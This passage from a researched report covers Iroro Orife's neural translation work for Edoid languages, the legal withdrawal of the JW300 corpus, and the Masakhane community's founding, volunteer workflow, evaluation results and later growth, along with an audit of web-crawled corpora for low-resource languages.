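Orife released his models, code and datasets, but JW300 later ran into legal trouble. Agić and Vulić had described its licence on their conference poster as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish", roughly a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use, although the Jehovah's Witnesses' own terms were stricter.

*Masakhane*, an undated case study of the community's use of the corpus, gives the fullest account. In 2023 the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology in Nairobi carried out a legal audit and found that the website's copyright notice expressly prohibited text and data mining, the automated collection and analysis of large amounts of text. Masakhane's organisers asked for permission, but the Jehovah's Witnesses refused. The community then stopped using JW300 and put more effort into collecting its own data.

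The case study makes at least one clear mistake: it says JW300 covers more than 300 African languages. But other researchers confirm the main events. Van Gassen's *Open but Incompatible* (2026) reports that OPUS, a public collection of parallel texts, removed JW300 after a legal audit confirmed that the corpus violated the website's terms of service. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) also attributes the withdrawal to copyright problems.

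A researcher's right to use such text depends partly on where they work. European Union law allows research organisations to mine text for scientific purposes even if a contract forbids it, and the American fair use doctrine may also protect some research. Most African countries have no clear equivalent. As the case study points out, members of one international project could therefore face different legal risks for the same work.

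The withdrawal makes Orife's experiment harder to repeat or extend, because researchers can no longer get the corpus from OPUS. It also leaves the next Edoid translation project short of text. The Bible is the obvious replacement, but its language is also narrowly religious.

### Which systems cover these languages now?

Several translation resources from 2025 and 2026 include Yorùbá but none of Orife's four languages. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), a test of whole-document translation, covers five African languages, each with more than 20 million speakers. Its creators chose them partly for their number of speakers and web presence. *AfriNLLB* (2026) describes compact models for ten African languages. SMOL covers 115 languages, including Efik, Tiv and Nigeria's three largest languages, but no Edoid language.

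Meta's Omnilingual MT is the most ambitious of these projects, with support for more than 1,600 languages. Alastruey and colleagues estimate that it can translate from just over 400 of them sufficiently well, about twice as many as earlier models. It has some ability to translate into about 1,200, though translating into a language is harder than translating from it. The project's main human-made test, BOUQuET, covers several kinds of everyday writing in 275 languages, but Èdó, Ésán, Urhobo and Isoko are not included, so it cannot measure how well the system handles ordinary text in any of the four.

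Orife expected that speakers of mainly oral languages would gain most from speech-to-speech translation. A text translator is useful only to people who can read and type the language, while a speech system can let someone talk in Urhobo and hear the answer in Urhobo. One common design recognises the words, translates them and reads out the result in a synthetic voice. Mistakes build up across these three steps. If each step handled 80% of sentences correctly, and their mistakes were independent, only about 51% of sentences would be correct after all three.

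The recognition step has become easier to attempt since 2020. Keren and colleagues built a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had no recogniser before. Speakers of other languages can give it a handful of recordings with transcripts and get a rough transcription of new speech, though a fully trained system would be more accurate. Like Orife, the team stress the needs of oral communities, whose recorded folktales and speeches are hard to search without transcripts.

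Data for full speech-to-speech translation is scarcer. In 2026 *NaijaS2ST* introduced about 50 hours of speech per language for Igbo, Hausa, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin, paired with English. An Edoid version would first need recordings, and Niger-Volta LTI's audio-corpus tools for Urhobo and Èdó could help with those.

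## How did Masakhane begin, and what was his part in it?

Masakhane, the community whose notebook Orife used for his Edoid models, takes its name from the isiZulu for "we build together". The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African machine-learning meeting, used the word before the community existed. Its organisers called the word "more than just a slogan" in *Together We Build* (2019), a report on the 2018 meeting.

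The community dates its founding to the next Indaba, held in Nairobi in 2019. The date comes from *Masakhane*, a short 2020 paper with 25 named authors, including Orife. The paper lists no founders, so their names have to come from press reports and biographies.

### Who founded it?

An early press report, VentureBeat's *The Masakhane project wants machine translation and AI to transform Africa* (27 November 2019), names Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus, both from South Africa, as the project's creators. The project formed after lectures and conversations at the Indaba and the Sauti Yetu NLP Unconference. Abbott and Martinus had already released a paper on translating English into Setswana in 2018, and in 2019 they presented translation models for five South African languages at a major conference in Florence.

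Slator's *The Masakhane Project Puts Africa on the Machine Translation Map*, from early 2020, also calls Abbott and Martinus the co-founders. Both articles draw on interviews from the project's first months, so they are better evidence than most later sources.

Later accounts disagree on some details. *Volunteers develop first machine translation benchmarks for 30 African languages* (Fourie-Basson, 2021) credits Abbott alone. But the same article describes Abbott running language sessions with Damara speakers in Namibia, which *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) attributes to a Namibian participant. QCon London's speaker biography (*Speaker*) dates Abbott's co-founding to 2017, two years before the community's own date.

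Herman Kamper, a speech researcher at Stellenbosch University, describes a more collective beginning in the Daily Maverick's *AI could make African languages more accessible with machine translation*. He says a room of people from across Africa decided at the 2019 Indaba to build translation systems for as many of their languages as they could. The Carnegie Endowment's *Vukosi Marivate* lists Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria, as a co-founder of the Masakhane Research Foundation. The foundation is the organisation that now receives grants, and founding it was not necessarily the same as starting the community.

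None of these accounts names Orife as a founder or places him in Nairobi, so the claim that he co-founded Masakhane with Abbott would need other evidence, such as a statement from one of them. He was clearly an early participant, since he co-authored the community's paper within about a year of the founding.

The 25 names on that paper are in random order, so Orife's coming first doesn't mean he led the project. According to a footnote, the authors randomised the order "in rebellion against the status attributed to author order". They put ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", ahead of the names to represent the whole community.

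### Did his language work lead to Masakhane?

Masakhane began with translation, and its founders had their own work to build on. Orife's first Yorùbá paper could have influenced them, since it was published in April 2018, before the Nairobi meeting, but it was about restoring tone marks. The list of problems facing African-language research on the community's website, *Masakhane*, comes from a 2019 paper by Martinus. Existing resources were hard to find, researchers rarely shared their code, and there were no public benchmarks (published results on a fixed test that others could try to beat). Masakhane's methods address each of these problems.

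There is much better evidence that Masakhane influenced Orife. His Edoid paper of March 2020 used the community's notebook. Its title, *Towards Neural Machine Translation for Edoid Languages*, differs by one word from that of Abbott and Martinus's 2018 paper, *Towards Neural Machine Translation for African Languages*. Nekoto and colleagues list two of Orife's 2020 papers among the works that participants had "gone on to publish". Kotlarska (2026), in *AI for social good*, counts the four Edoid models among Masakhane's early projects. She calls their scores competitive, but that overstates the Ésán model's 6.25 BLEU.

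Orife may also have learned of the JW300 corpus through Masakhane. Abbott told VentureBeat that the group started using it after attending the Florence conference. For one language, JW300 increased the available text from about 20,000 sentence pairs to a million. But the corpus was public, so Orife could have found it himself.

Orife had already trained the same kinds of neural network for at least two years in his earlier work, so he did not need Masakhane to teach him the basics. The notebook gave him a ready-made way to apply these networks to four more languages.

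### How did a newcomer take part?

A newcomer chose a language, usually their own, and opened the notebook, a web document that combines explanations with runnable code. They followed its steps to prepare the data, then set up, train and test a model. The parallel text came from JW300, and the training software was Joey NMT, a translation toolkit written for beginners. Everything ran on one free graphics processor for a limited number of hours. The newcomer then published the data, code and score on GitHub, where others could check and improve them.

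Participants did not need a degree or research experience. Members helped one another on the chat service Slack and at weekly online meetings, and shared the meeting notes so that people could miss a week. Some contributions were small. Kamper told the Daily Maverick he had spent only three days on his. A Google Cloud grant covered computing for languages with more text, which needed more power than the free service offered.

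The organisers picked the English sentences that appeared in the most languages, reserved them as shared test sentences, and removed them from the training data for every language. Otherwise, an English sentence in the Urhobo test set could also appear, with its Isoko translation, in the Isoko training set. That does no harm while each language has its own model, but a model later trained on both languages would already have been trained on the English half of a test question. The drawback of this selection is that a sentence found in dozens of translations is likely to be a common one, so the test favours stock phrases.

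The community grew quickly. VentureBeat counted about 60 contributors in November 2019. The community's 2020 paper, *Masakhane*, reported 144 participants from 17 African countries, plus some in the United States and Germany, by 14 February 2020. Twenty-five of them had published 30 translation results for 28 African languages. For the same month, the community's website lists more than 49 results for more than 38 languages. These numbers are close to those Nekoto and colleagues reported later in 2020, so someone probably updated the website without changing the date.

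### The participatory-research paper

Nekoto and colleagues argue that a shortage of data is only part of what holds back translation for African languages. They describe translation research as a chain of roles in which content creators write in the language, translators translate their writing, curators select and check the material, language technologists build models, and evaluators judge the output.

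For English and French, each role supports the others because better systems lead to more translation, which provides more data for better systems. For many African languages, no one fills some of the roles. Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had no Wikipedia articles in May 2020, and Igbo had 1,487 for 27 million speakers. A curator who cannot read the language may miss misspelled or wrongly matched sentences, and an evaluator who cannot read it has to rely on an automatic score.

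The paper proposes filling these roles with people who speak the languages, and letting them help choose the research questions as well as supply the data. Masakhane did not assign fixed roles. Someone who joined to translate school materials could learn to train a model, and a researcher from abroad could teach them while learning about the language. In one case, the community put a translator at South Africa's parliament in touch with a language technologist, which opened up parliamentary text that had been public but hard to access.

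After about a year, the community had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. Thirty-three of them had contributed 46 benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages, from French into two more, and from three languages into English. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. According to the community's earlier paper, 37 people answered its survey, so this probably means 32 people. Those who had found the community useful may have been more likely to answer.

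Speakers of the languages also checked some of the translations, which researchers had rarely done for African languages. Eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in ten days. The sentences came from a COVID-19 survey and from TED talks, because the team wanted to know how models trained mostly on religious text would do on other subjects. Correcting a translation gives a direct measure of its quality, the human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER):

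HTER = edits made / words in the corrected translation

If a volunteer makes three edits and the corrected sentence has ten words, the HTER is 0.3. A lower score is better, and a score above 1 means the sentence needed more edits than there are words in the corrected version. On the COVID-19 survey, the model for Dendi, a language of Benin and its neighbours, scored 1.11 and the Shona model scored 0.53.

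The team also calculated BLEU scores against the corrected translations, which allows a rough comparison with the scores on JW300:

| Language | Training sentences | BLEU, JW300 | BLEU, COVID-19 survey | BLEU, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 0.27 | not tested |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.29 | 3.03 | 9.76 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.07 | 15.43 | not tested |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.33 | not tested | 7.90 |
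| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.11 | 26.96 and 26.56 | 20.42 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 11.94 | 33.74 |
| Yorùbá | 415,100 | 38.62 | 85.92 | 49.22 |
| Shona | 712,455 | 30.84 | 31.31 | not tested |
| Swahili | 875,558 | 48.94 | not tested | 60.47 |

Six of the nine models scored lower outside JW300, most of them by a wide margin. The real decline was probably larger, because volunteers who correct a machine translation tend to keep whatever is acceptable. The corrected version is then closer to the machine's output than an independent translation would be, which raises the BLEU score. Nekoto and colleagues concluded that JW300 scores were misleading and that the amount of training data better predicted how a model would do on new subjects.

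The Fon model had about as much training text as Orife's Edoid model for Urhobo and a similar JW300 score, but its score fell by half on the COVID-19 survey, even with the more generous scoring. The Urhobo model might well have done no better on health information.

The evaluation also has limits. Yorùbá's score of 85.92 is hard to believe, because the model scored 38.62 on the kind of text it was trained on. A lenient volunteer may explain part of the high score. Igbo had almost the same amount of training text but scored only 11.94. The team attributes this to Igbo's many dialects, which the model mixed while the volunteer had to choose one. Two people evaluated the Hausa translations of the survey, and their sentence scores agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement). The survey had just 39 questions and statements, and the TED samples had 30 to 120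 sentences.

Nekoto and colleagues ask readers to treat Masakhane itself as an experiment in participatory research. Volunteers, many without research training, produced dozens of working baselines in a year. But there was no comparison group, so the experiment cannot show that this approach works better than paying a smaller team of speakers and engineers. Their paper was one of two to win the Wikimedia Foundation's first research award.

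Orife's individual contribution to the paper is documented only in the two papers it cites. His place in the author list again doesn't indicate his role, because the names are in reverse alphabetical order by first name. He and Timi Fasubaa both gave Niger-Volta LTI as their affiliation.

### Checking text from the web

Text collected automatically from the web was a possible alternative to JW300, which was so narrow. In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues tested the quality of such text by manually checking samples from 205 single-language or language-pair corpora in five large public datasets. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix contain matched translations, while OSCAR and mC4 contain single-language text.

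At least 15 of the corpora had no usable text. In a significant fraction, fewer than half the sentences were of acceptable quality. Many also had wrong or ambiguous language labels. The problems were worst for languages with little data.

Small languages suffer most, partly because web crawls contain so much more English. Suppose that a crawl contains a billion English sentences and 10,000 in Èdó, and that a program for identifying languages finds every Èdó sentence but mistakes one English sentence in 10,000 for Èdó. The resulting "Èdó" corpus would have 10,000 real sentences and 100,000 English ones, so 91% of it would be English. The English corpus would lose only 0.01% of its sentences.

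A researcher who counts only the sentences in such a corpus could conclude that a language has plenty of data when it has almost none. Kreutzer and colleagues showed that even people who did not speak a language well could detect the errors, so the datasets' publishers could have found many of them with a quick manual check. The team also ran automatic analyses and recommended ways to evaluate and improve such collections.

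Orife is one of the audit's many authors, and his share of the work is not public. He listed both Niger-Volta LTI and Masakhane as affiliations, so he still identified with the community when the paper came out. He also co-wrote *MasakhaNER* with Adelani, Muhammad and others, which released African-language text with labeled names, such as those of people and places.

### Masakhane in 2026

Masakhane has since become much larger and better funded. Marivate puts its membership at more than 3,000 researchers and innovators, according to Qazini's *Vukosi Marivate Is Giving African Languages a Voice in the AI Revolution*. In September 2025 the Masakhane Research Foundation received a 40-month grant of almost $5 million, according to the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). The foundation anchors the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which develops datasets and tools for more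 than 50 languages and funds other groups. In August 2026 the Hub and its partners chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications for grants of up to $250,000, as reported in Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Chenai Chair leads the Hub, and Kathleen Siminyu, an early Masakhane member from Kenya, chairs the foundation's board. Orife is not among the leaders and staff on the Hub's website, though he could still volunteer in the wider community.
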